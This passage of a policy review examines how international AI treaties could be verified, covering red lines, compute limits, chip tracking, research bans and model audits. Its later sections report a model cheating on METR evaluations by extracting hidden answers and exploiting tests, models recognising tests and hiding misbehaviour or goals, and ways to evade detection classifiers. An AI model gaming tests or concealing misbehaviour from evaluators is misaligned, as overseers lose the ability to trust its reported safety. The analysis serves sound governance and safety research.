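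The record of framework conventions is mixed. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and its first protocol with binding targets for developed countries, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. A similar delay for AI would leave states bound only by general duties through many generations of models. Villalobos and Maas try to reduce this risk by listing the expected protocols from the start, with timetables, and by setting up the institution and its verification methods in the convention itself. A state could still join the convention but decline the most important protocol.

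Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route as one possibility. The United States and China would begin with joint statements and limited disclosure, then notify each other of major training runs, and finally negotiate binding limits. The two approaches are therefore compatible, since a framework convention can end in a strict ban if the parties write one into a protocol.

### Which red lines are specific

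The Global Call asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples and leave the legal text to negotiators. Here, a red line is specific if two competent inspectors with the same evidence would agree on whether it had been crossed. Some of the examples nearly meet this standard, but others only appear to.

A ban on AI that passes itself off as human is fairly specific, and an inspector can talk to the service and see whether it discloses that it is an AI. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons is also specific, but it is harder to verify because the evidence lies in some of a government's most secret procedures. It is also less clear whether the ban applies if a human formally gives the order but has two minutes to review an AI recommendation.

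The proposed ban on systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation is ambiguous, despite its equally firm wording. "Can" might mean that a system succeeds once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time, and the result may depend on which tools the tester provides. It is also unclear whether an operator who told a system to "do whatever is necessary", without thinking about copying, has authorised it to copy itself. Negotiators could make the rule specific by listing tasks and a pass mark in an annex, but a system that failed those tasks might still copy itself in some other way.

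A ban on AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction has a similar problem, because search engines and chemistry textbooks also help a little. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion to test in a randomised trial whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI help. A treaty could then prohibit AI that raises their success rate by more than a set amount, although the trial would have to stop well short of a real weapon.

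Another example of a red line would ban systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. An inspector can watch a shutdown drill, but a drill on a system that still follows instructions does not show what would happen with one that had stopped following them. Read strictly, this red line might also ban publishing a powerful model's parameters, since nobody can switch off every downloaded copy. Governments that endorsed the red line might not realise they had agreed to that.

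A 2024 statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued after a meeting in Beijing has the loosest wording. It opposes AI systems that "unduly" increase their own power, and inspectors could agree on everything a system had done but still disagree about whether it had increased its power unduly.

### Relaxing the limits and leaving the treaty

Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest governments might first look for a research field that has spent years solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Other possible conditions are expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop the technology. The treaty articles include none of these conditions. The agreement has unlimited duration, and loosening it depends on the Executive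 Council, where either founding member has a veto.

Such conditions are hard to write into a treaty partly because of Finke's trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. An end date of 1 January 2040 for the ban would be easy to verify, but it would have nothing to do with whether AI was safe. Passing a published set of safety tests would be a somewhat better guide, though developers could train their systems to pass. A two-thirds vote of an expert panel is easy to count, but the parties would fight over who sat on the panel. The condition everyone cares about is that superintelligence can be built safely, and there is no accepted way to check that.

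The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Pollsters can survey scientists and the public, but governments would still have to decide how broad a consensus is enough.

Vague wording probably does less harm in a clause about relaxing limits than in the limits themselves. If the parties disagree about whether a condition for relaxing the limits has been met, the limits stay in place and nobody has cheated, whereas if they disagree about whether a state has broken a ban, one of them may retaliate. This holds only if the parties must decide jointly, because a government that could decide for itself that AI had become safe could use the clause to escape the limits.

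The limits can also loosen without any decision. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either founding member can restore the old threshold by blocking approval. If research kept making training three times more efficient each year, leaving a threshold unchanged for two years would have the same effect as raising it ninefold. Miotti and Wasil's annual review would be less frequent than some researchers on compute thresholds recommend. Scholefield and colleagues cite two of them, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, as recommending revisions as often as every couple of months.

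Article XV lets a state withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, compared with the four months that Finke recommends. During that year, the state must remove its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. Other states can still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. MIRI describes this as a process for orderly withdrawal, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to follow it.

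Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving the treaty, such as installing switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. They leave these out of the draft. A treaty that is nearly impossible to leave would offer more protection if it were in force, but a powerful state would probably be less willing to sign it.

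### What each side says against the other

People who favour risk-based rules object that a compute limit would not cover some dangers, such as a new method that needed few chips, and could restrict harmless work, for example by delaying a useful medical model. Scher and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that a low limit with exceptions is safer than a rule based on abilities that nobody can predict. They rely on the research ban to address dangerous small models.

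That answer works less well for systems that improve by using more computation after training. The draft mostly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models, because the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that more capable systems would also require controls on everyday use, which would be more invasive. Their treaty therefore becomes less adequate the longer governments wait to sign it.

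The opposing objection is that countries cannot police their rivals' compliance with a rule about acceptable risk. A government could judge its own companies leniently, and other countries would struggle to prove bad faith. Scher and colleagues also doubt that any regulator knows enough to judge which risks are acceptable, since nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

Scholefield and colleagues can reply that their threshold is also measurable, so rivals could at least tell which models needed an audit. They combine tests of the model with checks on security and management so that the decision does not rest on one unreliable test. They add that security and management audits are routine in other dangerous industries and could start now, while governments may not support stricter measures until AI has caused visible harm. This is a good argument that their treaty is easier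 to start, but a weaker answer to the complaint about policing, because rivals could still dispute the audit results.

The ban and the audit design are more alike than their labels suggest, because both give somebody the power to judge a model. They differ more in what happens when the judges cannot agree. Scher and colleagues' agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP unless the technical body grants an exception that neither founding member vetoes. Scholefield and colleagues' wording seems to let development continue unless the institutes find the risk unacceptable. Letting development continue by default could be disastrous if tests often miss dangerous abilities, while banning it by default could block a great deal of safe work if tests are reliable. A treaty could also forbid training above the threshold until the institutes have audited and approved it. Scher and colleagues' agreement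 already has a similar rule between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but there the approval must come from American and Chinese inspectors.

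## Technical studies of checking limits on compute, chips and research

Both the ban and the audit designs require measuring how much computation a training run used. Research on how inspectors could do this consists mostly of designs and feasibility estimates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

The basic calculation is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives it as

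FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips,

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. An H100's peak is about 10^15 FLOP a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about 29 days, and sixteen would take about five years. Scher and colleagues' estimate for sixteen H100s implies only two years, because it assumes that the chips work about two and a half times as fast. Inspectors who had counted every chip could therefore still misjudge the size of a run by that much if they did not know how hard the chips were working.

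A treaty could avoid this problem by capping the computing power at a site instead of the total computation in a run. Inspectors would then only have to count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one proposal with a cap of 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed. But at 40 per cent utilisation, that many H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in three days, so a cap on computing power would have to be far lower to replace the limit in (a).

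### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Inspectors would start with chipmakers because there are so few. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make leading AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the plant, and every company that tested, packaged, shipped or installed it would document the handover. The final owner would register the chip's location and report any later sale.

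It is harder to account for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. A duty to declare chips would fill much of this gap, but a register that was 99.9 per cent complete would still omit about 20,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s and were used in groups of 1,000, they could together complete about twenty banned runs a month.

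At a declared site, inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the register. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. A sample only covers the day of the visit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and jointly monitored gates to stop anyone from moving chips between visits. They think governments willing to admit foreign inspectors could set up registers and physical counts within a year and monitor the gates within two.

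A server could eventually confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from the most capable governments, and expect more secure chips to take at least two years.

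The parties also have to decide which computers to leave out. They can exclude most ordinary processors and gaming chips, but excluding small data centres is riskier. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters by linking computers on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this method can keep up with the frontier, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it will work with little loss of efficiency, so their plans cover small data centres too. Moving chips into fewer buildings would make monitoring cheaper, and companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

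### Confirming what the declared chips computed

Under compute accounting, each operator would keep a ledger of the jobs its chips had run, and inspectors would confirm enough entries to show that the remaining chip time was too short for a banned run. The larger the site, the larger the share of its work they would have to confirm. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors would have to confirm more than 90 per cent of the month's work to rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP. If the run could be spread over a whole year, they would have to confirm more than 99.2 per cent of the year's work.

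Small errors in estimating chip utilisation matter too. If inspectors assumed 40 per cent and the actual figure was 44 per cent, the computation they missed in a month would be enough for a banned run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting a job's utilisation and power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the information needed to check compute use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that these companies report each customer's total computation to the US export-control agency twice a year. The companies would need to share data, since a customer might rent from several of them. Half-yearly reports would be too infrequent for a training ban, because 1,000 H100s could complete six runs of 10^24 FLOP between reports.

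The most direct way to confirm a ledger entry is to run part of the job again. The operator would send the code and data to a data centre that both governments trusted, and the centre would report only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call this shared data centre "a tall order", because the code and the model's parameters could be among a government's most sensitive secrets. The same AI computation does not always produce exactly the same output, so the inspectors need to know how much difference to allow.

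Inspectors could collect less sensitive information from outside the chips, such as power use and network traffic. Training tends to produce a recognisable pattern in both, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who are. Even 95 per cent accuracy would probably not be enough where more than 99 per cent of a year's computation must be accounted for.

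Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but cannot exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing networking equipment and does not require access to code. Their example is a group of 128 chips. However, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in a little over seven months, so a limit that low would require smaller groups or another way for inspectors to check for long training runs.

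### Recording traffic without reading it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. For each piece of traffic, the device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspecting government would receive only the hashes. The operator would keep the original data and, when challenged, send selected records to a secure facility, which would check them against the hashes and the declared jobs.

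Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the device, so the design uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable and let each side check the other's equipment. The operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes come from the real traffic. The device also rewrites technical fields and timings that someone could use to hide a message.

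Random sampling works well when false records are fairly common. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding one, regardless of the volume of traffic. If one in a million is false, inspectors would need about 3.2 million checks for the same chance.

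The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of a secret training run out of the building. It would not detect the run directly, and somebody would still have to check that there are no other connections. It also depends on accurate re-running, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to other researchers. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so governments could afford to test one well before they agreed on a treaty.

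### Six layers, and how soon they could work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines methods like these into six layers. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so that an agreement could still be verified if one layer failed.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Trustworthy logs of what each chip ran | Current chips may be insecure, and a rival may distrust their maker |
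| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, to compare with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total work, to compare with the sum of the declared jobs | Inspectors need a trusted data centre to re-run jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
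| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not need the other state's consent | Third countries cannot easily check it |

Governments would need fairly little preparation to start the three layers that rely on people. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers had made substantial progress.

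Estimates of how long this would take differ mainly because some plans modify existing chips and others replace them. Scher and Thiergart think that in one to two years engineers could develop a secure processor to sit beside each existing chip, and that producing and fitting it would take about another year. Ansari cites an estimate that building similar functions into new chips would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough of those chips are in use. Harack and colleagues estimate five years, based partly on a scheme that combines monitoring hardware in data centres with a shared facility for confidential checks. All of these figures are researchers' judgements rather than timings of a real deployment.

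Ansari also argues that governments may no longer be able to insist on the new hardware if chip production spreads to more countries and training becomes easier to distribute. Ansari estimates that this would happen between about 2032 and 2036, so chips that take six to eight years to develop and deploy might arrive too late.

Ansari says the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. That is true of the electronic ones, but governments could already use physical inspection, which is also on Ansari's core list. An early treaty would have to rely heavily on inspectors inside data centres, which would put secrets at risk. Scher and colleagues' fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check, which would be expensive if those chips were doing useful work.

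### Searching for undeclared chips

Inspectors also need to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large such a site must be for outsiders to notice it. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The times in this table assume 40 per cent utilisation.

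| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What outsiders could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 days | An unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | nine and a half months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | Almost nothing |

Detection therefore starts to fail at sites about ten times the size needed to break the limit within a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed if the owner tries to conceal them. Their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

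Electricity records would help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and smelters do too, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would produce false alarms. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, while Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, so inspectors would need good intelligence to choose which sites to visit.

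A hidden site also has no taps or sensors, so fewer of the six layers can help. If each layer independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, one that all six could detect would escape less than 2 per cent of the time, while one that only the three layers based on people could detect would escape 12.5 per cent of the time. The real chance of escape could be higher, because a government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken all three at once.

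For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. If every new chip went to a registered site, inspectors would only have to find the chips that were already unaccounted for when the treaty began. Waiting makes this harder, because factories keep producing chips that nobody tracks.

### Why research bans are harder to verify

Prohibited AI research would leave much less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s would perform that much computation in under four days.

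The chip rules in Scher and colleagues' draft would not detect such an experiment, because eight chips and 10^21 FLOP are both below the draft's monitoring limits. Negotiators could make the research ban more precise by listing every forbidden method. There would then be little dispute about whether an experiment recorded in a researcher's notebook was banned. But the ban would still be hard to verify, like the limit on oil discharges at sea, because inspectors would have to find out that the experiment had taken place.

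Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of declared chips, and three at the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best sources on secret projects, and suggests an American programme for reporting financial crime as a model. The programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

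For declared organisations, Scher favours software that reads their code and alerts inspectors only when something looks like banned research. The software would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need to know that the organisation had given it all the code. Inspectors could also work full time at the organisation, as American inspectors have at nuclear power plants since 1978. A model that improved for no declared reason would also suggest illegal research, but detecting the improvement depends on reliable tests of the model's abilities.

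Inspectors may be most likely to catch a secret research team when it tries to use its discovery. Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so the team would eventually want to test its method on more chips. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors could find the unfamiliar method in the team's training code. This check would fail if the team had a large enough secret data centre of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban.

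The number of people to monitor is manageable for now. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and guesses that making their work illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. But AI systems may take over much of the research before any treaty takes effect. These systems are easier to copy and hide than people, though inspectors could monitor them more closely without the same privacy concerns. Once AI systems can do the work unaided, a team with hidden chips would no longer need to recruit experts who might report it.

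### When efficiency gains erode the limit

The main objection to a fixed compute limit is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years. A hidden site with 100 H100s could then train it in about one month instead of nine and a half months, and the sixteen chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could train it in under seven months instead of five years.

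The actual rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the requirement could fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 in one year and about 3 to 28 in two. Scher also reports that some of the most important methods have different effects in small and large training runs, so a single average may mislead inspectors. A small hidden site might gain less than the average suggests.

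Some critics think these problems rule out numerical thresholds altogether. Ansari quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A limit on the original training run would also not cover later improvements to a model. Developers can train it further, often with less than 1 per cent of the original computation, or let it use more computation when it answers.

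Defenders of thresholds reply that the parties can revise them. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. One meant to identify only the most advanced models has to rise as developers build larger ones, and some researchers want the European Union to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. A ceiling meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years to prevent the same capability.

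Lowering the ceiling keeps the rule in line with the risk but makes it harder to verify. Sixteen H100s could reach the new ceiling in about three weeks, and inspectors would have little chance of finding a cluster that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds drop. The treaty would also cover more legitimate users, which would raise its cost and probably increase opposition to it.

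A research ban could slow the erosion even if inspectors missed some violations. If research effort fell by 90% and progress slowed in proportion, a ninefold gain would take 20 years instead of two. Progress may not slow in proportion, particularly if AI systems do the research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of the effect to future work. Registering chips early would help in either case, because inspectors can keep monitoring a chip at a declared site however low the limit falls.

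## Tests and audits of risk-management and outcome-only duties

A duty to manage risk applies to whatever a developer builds, so it does not weaken as training gets cheaper. But inspectors cannot tell from counting chips whether a developer took enough care, so they would have to test models and audit the companies that make them. An auditor can report on whether the developer followed the required process, whether that process was adequate, and whether the system is safe.

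Checking that a developer followed a process is much like checking a specific duty. Suppose an annex to the risk-management duty in (c) requires ten listed tests and a named official's approval before a developer releases a model. The auditor looks for ten sets of results and a signature that predates the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which auditors reproduce a company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. A company can forge records or run the tests carelessly, but auditors can expose much of this by repeating a sample of the tests and interviewing staff.

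Judging whether a risk-management process was adequate takes expertise, and experts can disagree. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with the report overall but doubted that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic had clearly run the tests, so the disagreement was about how much they could detect.

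Verifying that the system is safe is harder still, because safety depends on what the system will do in situations that nobody has yet observed. Suppose an auditor is 95 per cent sure that the developer followed the process, 70 per cent sure that the process was adequate if followed, and 80 per cent sure that a system which passes an adequate process is safe. The auditor can then be only 53 per cent sure that all three hold. A treaty that requires auditors to certify safety therefore requires much more of them than one that requires them to certify a process, even if they examine the same file.

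### Why trials cannot confirm that catastrophe is rare

Under the outcome-only duty in (b), inspectors who wanted reassurance before an escape could run the system many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, it will get through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

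(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If inspectors run 300 trials and see no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, inspectors need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails.

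A failure rate of one in a million would still be far too high for a widely used system. At a billion uses a year, it would mean about a thousand failures. For the expected number to be only one in ten years, the rate would have to be one in ten billion, and confirming that would take about 30 billion trials without a failure.

Each trial may also have to be long, because an AI agent could work for hours before anything went wrong. Three million trials of eight hours each would occupy 10,000 copies of the system for 100 days. By then the developer might have a newer model, and the results might not apply to it.

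The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of real use. If inspectors run 3,000 scenarios a thousand times each and the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is one in a thousand. The scenarios might also leave out a rare but important situation, such as an agent gaining access to the servers that store its own parameters. Random trials are an especially poor guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker will search for a request that makes the system fail and then repeat it.

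Tests can reveal danger much more easily than they can rule it out. If a system copies itself to an outside computer even once, testers know it can, but a system that never does so in a million tests may only have lacked the right opportunity.

### Capability thresholds

A treaty could base its threshold on a model's capabilities, which would avoid estimating the chance of catastrophe directly. One candidate measure is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

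The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts. The last column shows what each result would mean under a hypothetical treaty that banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Probably legal |
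| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably illegal |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Illegal |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. A government could cite 11.3 hours to defend its company while a rival cited 270 hours from the same test to accuse it.

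Negotiators could settle part of this by writing the scoring method into an annex, as Scher and colleagues' draft does for numerical precision in training. Inspectors would still have to decide which attempts were cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the annex would have to specify the wording too. Counting cheating as failure would also let a developer keep a capable model under the limit by doing nothing about its cheating, because a model that cheats often will score lower than an equally capable one that does not.

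METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to advise the public, but a rival government would have little reason to accept scores from the company under suspicion.

A compute threshold is only a proxy, but it avoids these difficulties because a model's behaviour does not affect the number of operations used to train it.

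### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also less informative if a model can tell them apart from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of AI systems at work, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

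The exact scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another, and that models judged records differently depending on which model had produced them. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer does not show whether it had recognised the test while doing the original task.

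Inspectors could instead look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test" in the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau examined six models with public parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). A simple classifier could partly separate test questions from ordinary chat using the models' internal activity, although the two sets also differed in style. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did show it.

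The evidence is less clear on how much this recognition changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering the internal signal changed how often models complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and another in which remarks about being tested had a limited effect.

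A small average gap between behaviour in tests and in real use would be reassuring for everyday errors but not for catastrophes. A model that misbehaved 0.5 percentage points more often in real use than in tests would exceed a limit of one in a million by a factor of 5,000. A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does, three million clean trials provide only as much evidence as 300,000, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test of the dangerous behaviour, even a billion clean trials would provide no evidence of how often it misbehaves in real use.

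Inspectors cannot apply a standard correction to test results, because the bias can go both ways. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly in a test because it has recognised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A treaty that treated every failed test as a breach could therefore produce false alarms.

Evaluators may sometimes decline to reach a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that would not assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. A treaty has to specify what happens in that case, but the proposal that relies on AI safety institutes does not.

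Good test results can be a reason for concern. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. METR says a traditional test before release cannot settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

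### The gap between what rules ask and what auditors can see

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this problem affects AI governance generally. The study covers 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including one vetoed bill. For each, it compares the access to AI systems that the instrument's evidence would require with the access that independent evaluators usually get, and calls the difference the audit gap. At the lowest level of access, an evaluator can only send a model requests and read its answers. Higher levels add company documents, then some view of the model's internal workings, then its full parameters and training data. The highest level is that of state bodies with legal powers to demand access.

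A green rating means evaluators can routinely verify what an instrument requires, amber means special access arrangements could make this possible, and red means the necessary access is not in general use. The table has three red ratings, 16 amber, one split between green and amber, and one instrument without a rating. The split rating went to Singapore's testing programme, which mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

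Their central argument does not depend on these ratings. A model that hides an unwanted goal during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Suppose an inspector thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal. If a model with such a goal would always pass the test, a pass leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. If it would fail one time in five, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8 per cent.

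For this reason, Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a certain ability, or that its bias or error rate on a defined task is within a limit, but not that it has no hidden goals or does not deceive. Ordinary tests therefore could not establish compliance with a treaty clause requiring each state to "ensure that no model has hidden objectives". A requirement that "no model fails more than 1 per cent of the tests in Annex B" would be easy to check, but meeting it would provide little evidence about hidden goals.

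Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings partly reflect a judgement about what evaluators should be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. The ratings are also hard to reproduce from Seth and Sankarapu's stated rule. They list the same access for California's SB-53 and South Korea's AI law, but rate SB-53 red and the Korean law amber. The red rating seems to come from the strong safety claims that they infer from SB-53's requirement to report on catastrophic risk. Their overall finding still held when they changed the ratings of five disputed instruments, but someone who read the laws as requiring only honest reports would find a much smaller gap.

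They propose that evaluators also examine models' internal activity. They cite a study in which a classifier reading this activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, however, the classifier would raise about a hundred false alarms for every true one. A developer could also train a model to evade the classifier.

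To make this harder, their proposed pilot would combine the classifier with two other kinds of evidence. Evaluators would disable parts of the model to see which ones its safe behaviour depends on, and would compare the model before and after safety training. They would work in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets them run checks without copying the model. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler checks could work today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full set is not yet practical for the largest models, which matter most for a treaty. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

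### Deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, largely because their auditors would examine much more than a model's answers, including the company's computing hardware, internal models, decisions, staff and products. Otherwise, for example, auditors who correctly approved a public chatbot could draw the wrong conclusion about a company that was using a more dangerous model internally. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026 and are very uncertain.

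| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks and rely heavily on company statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available |
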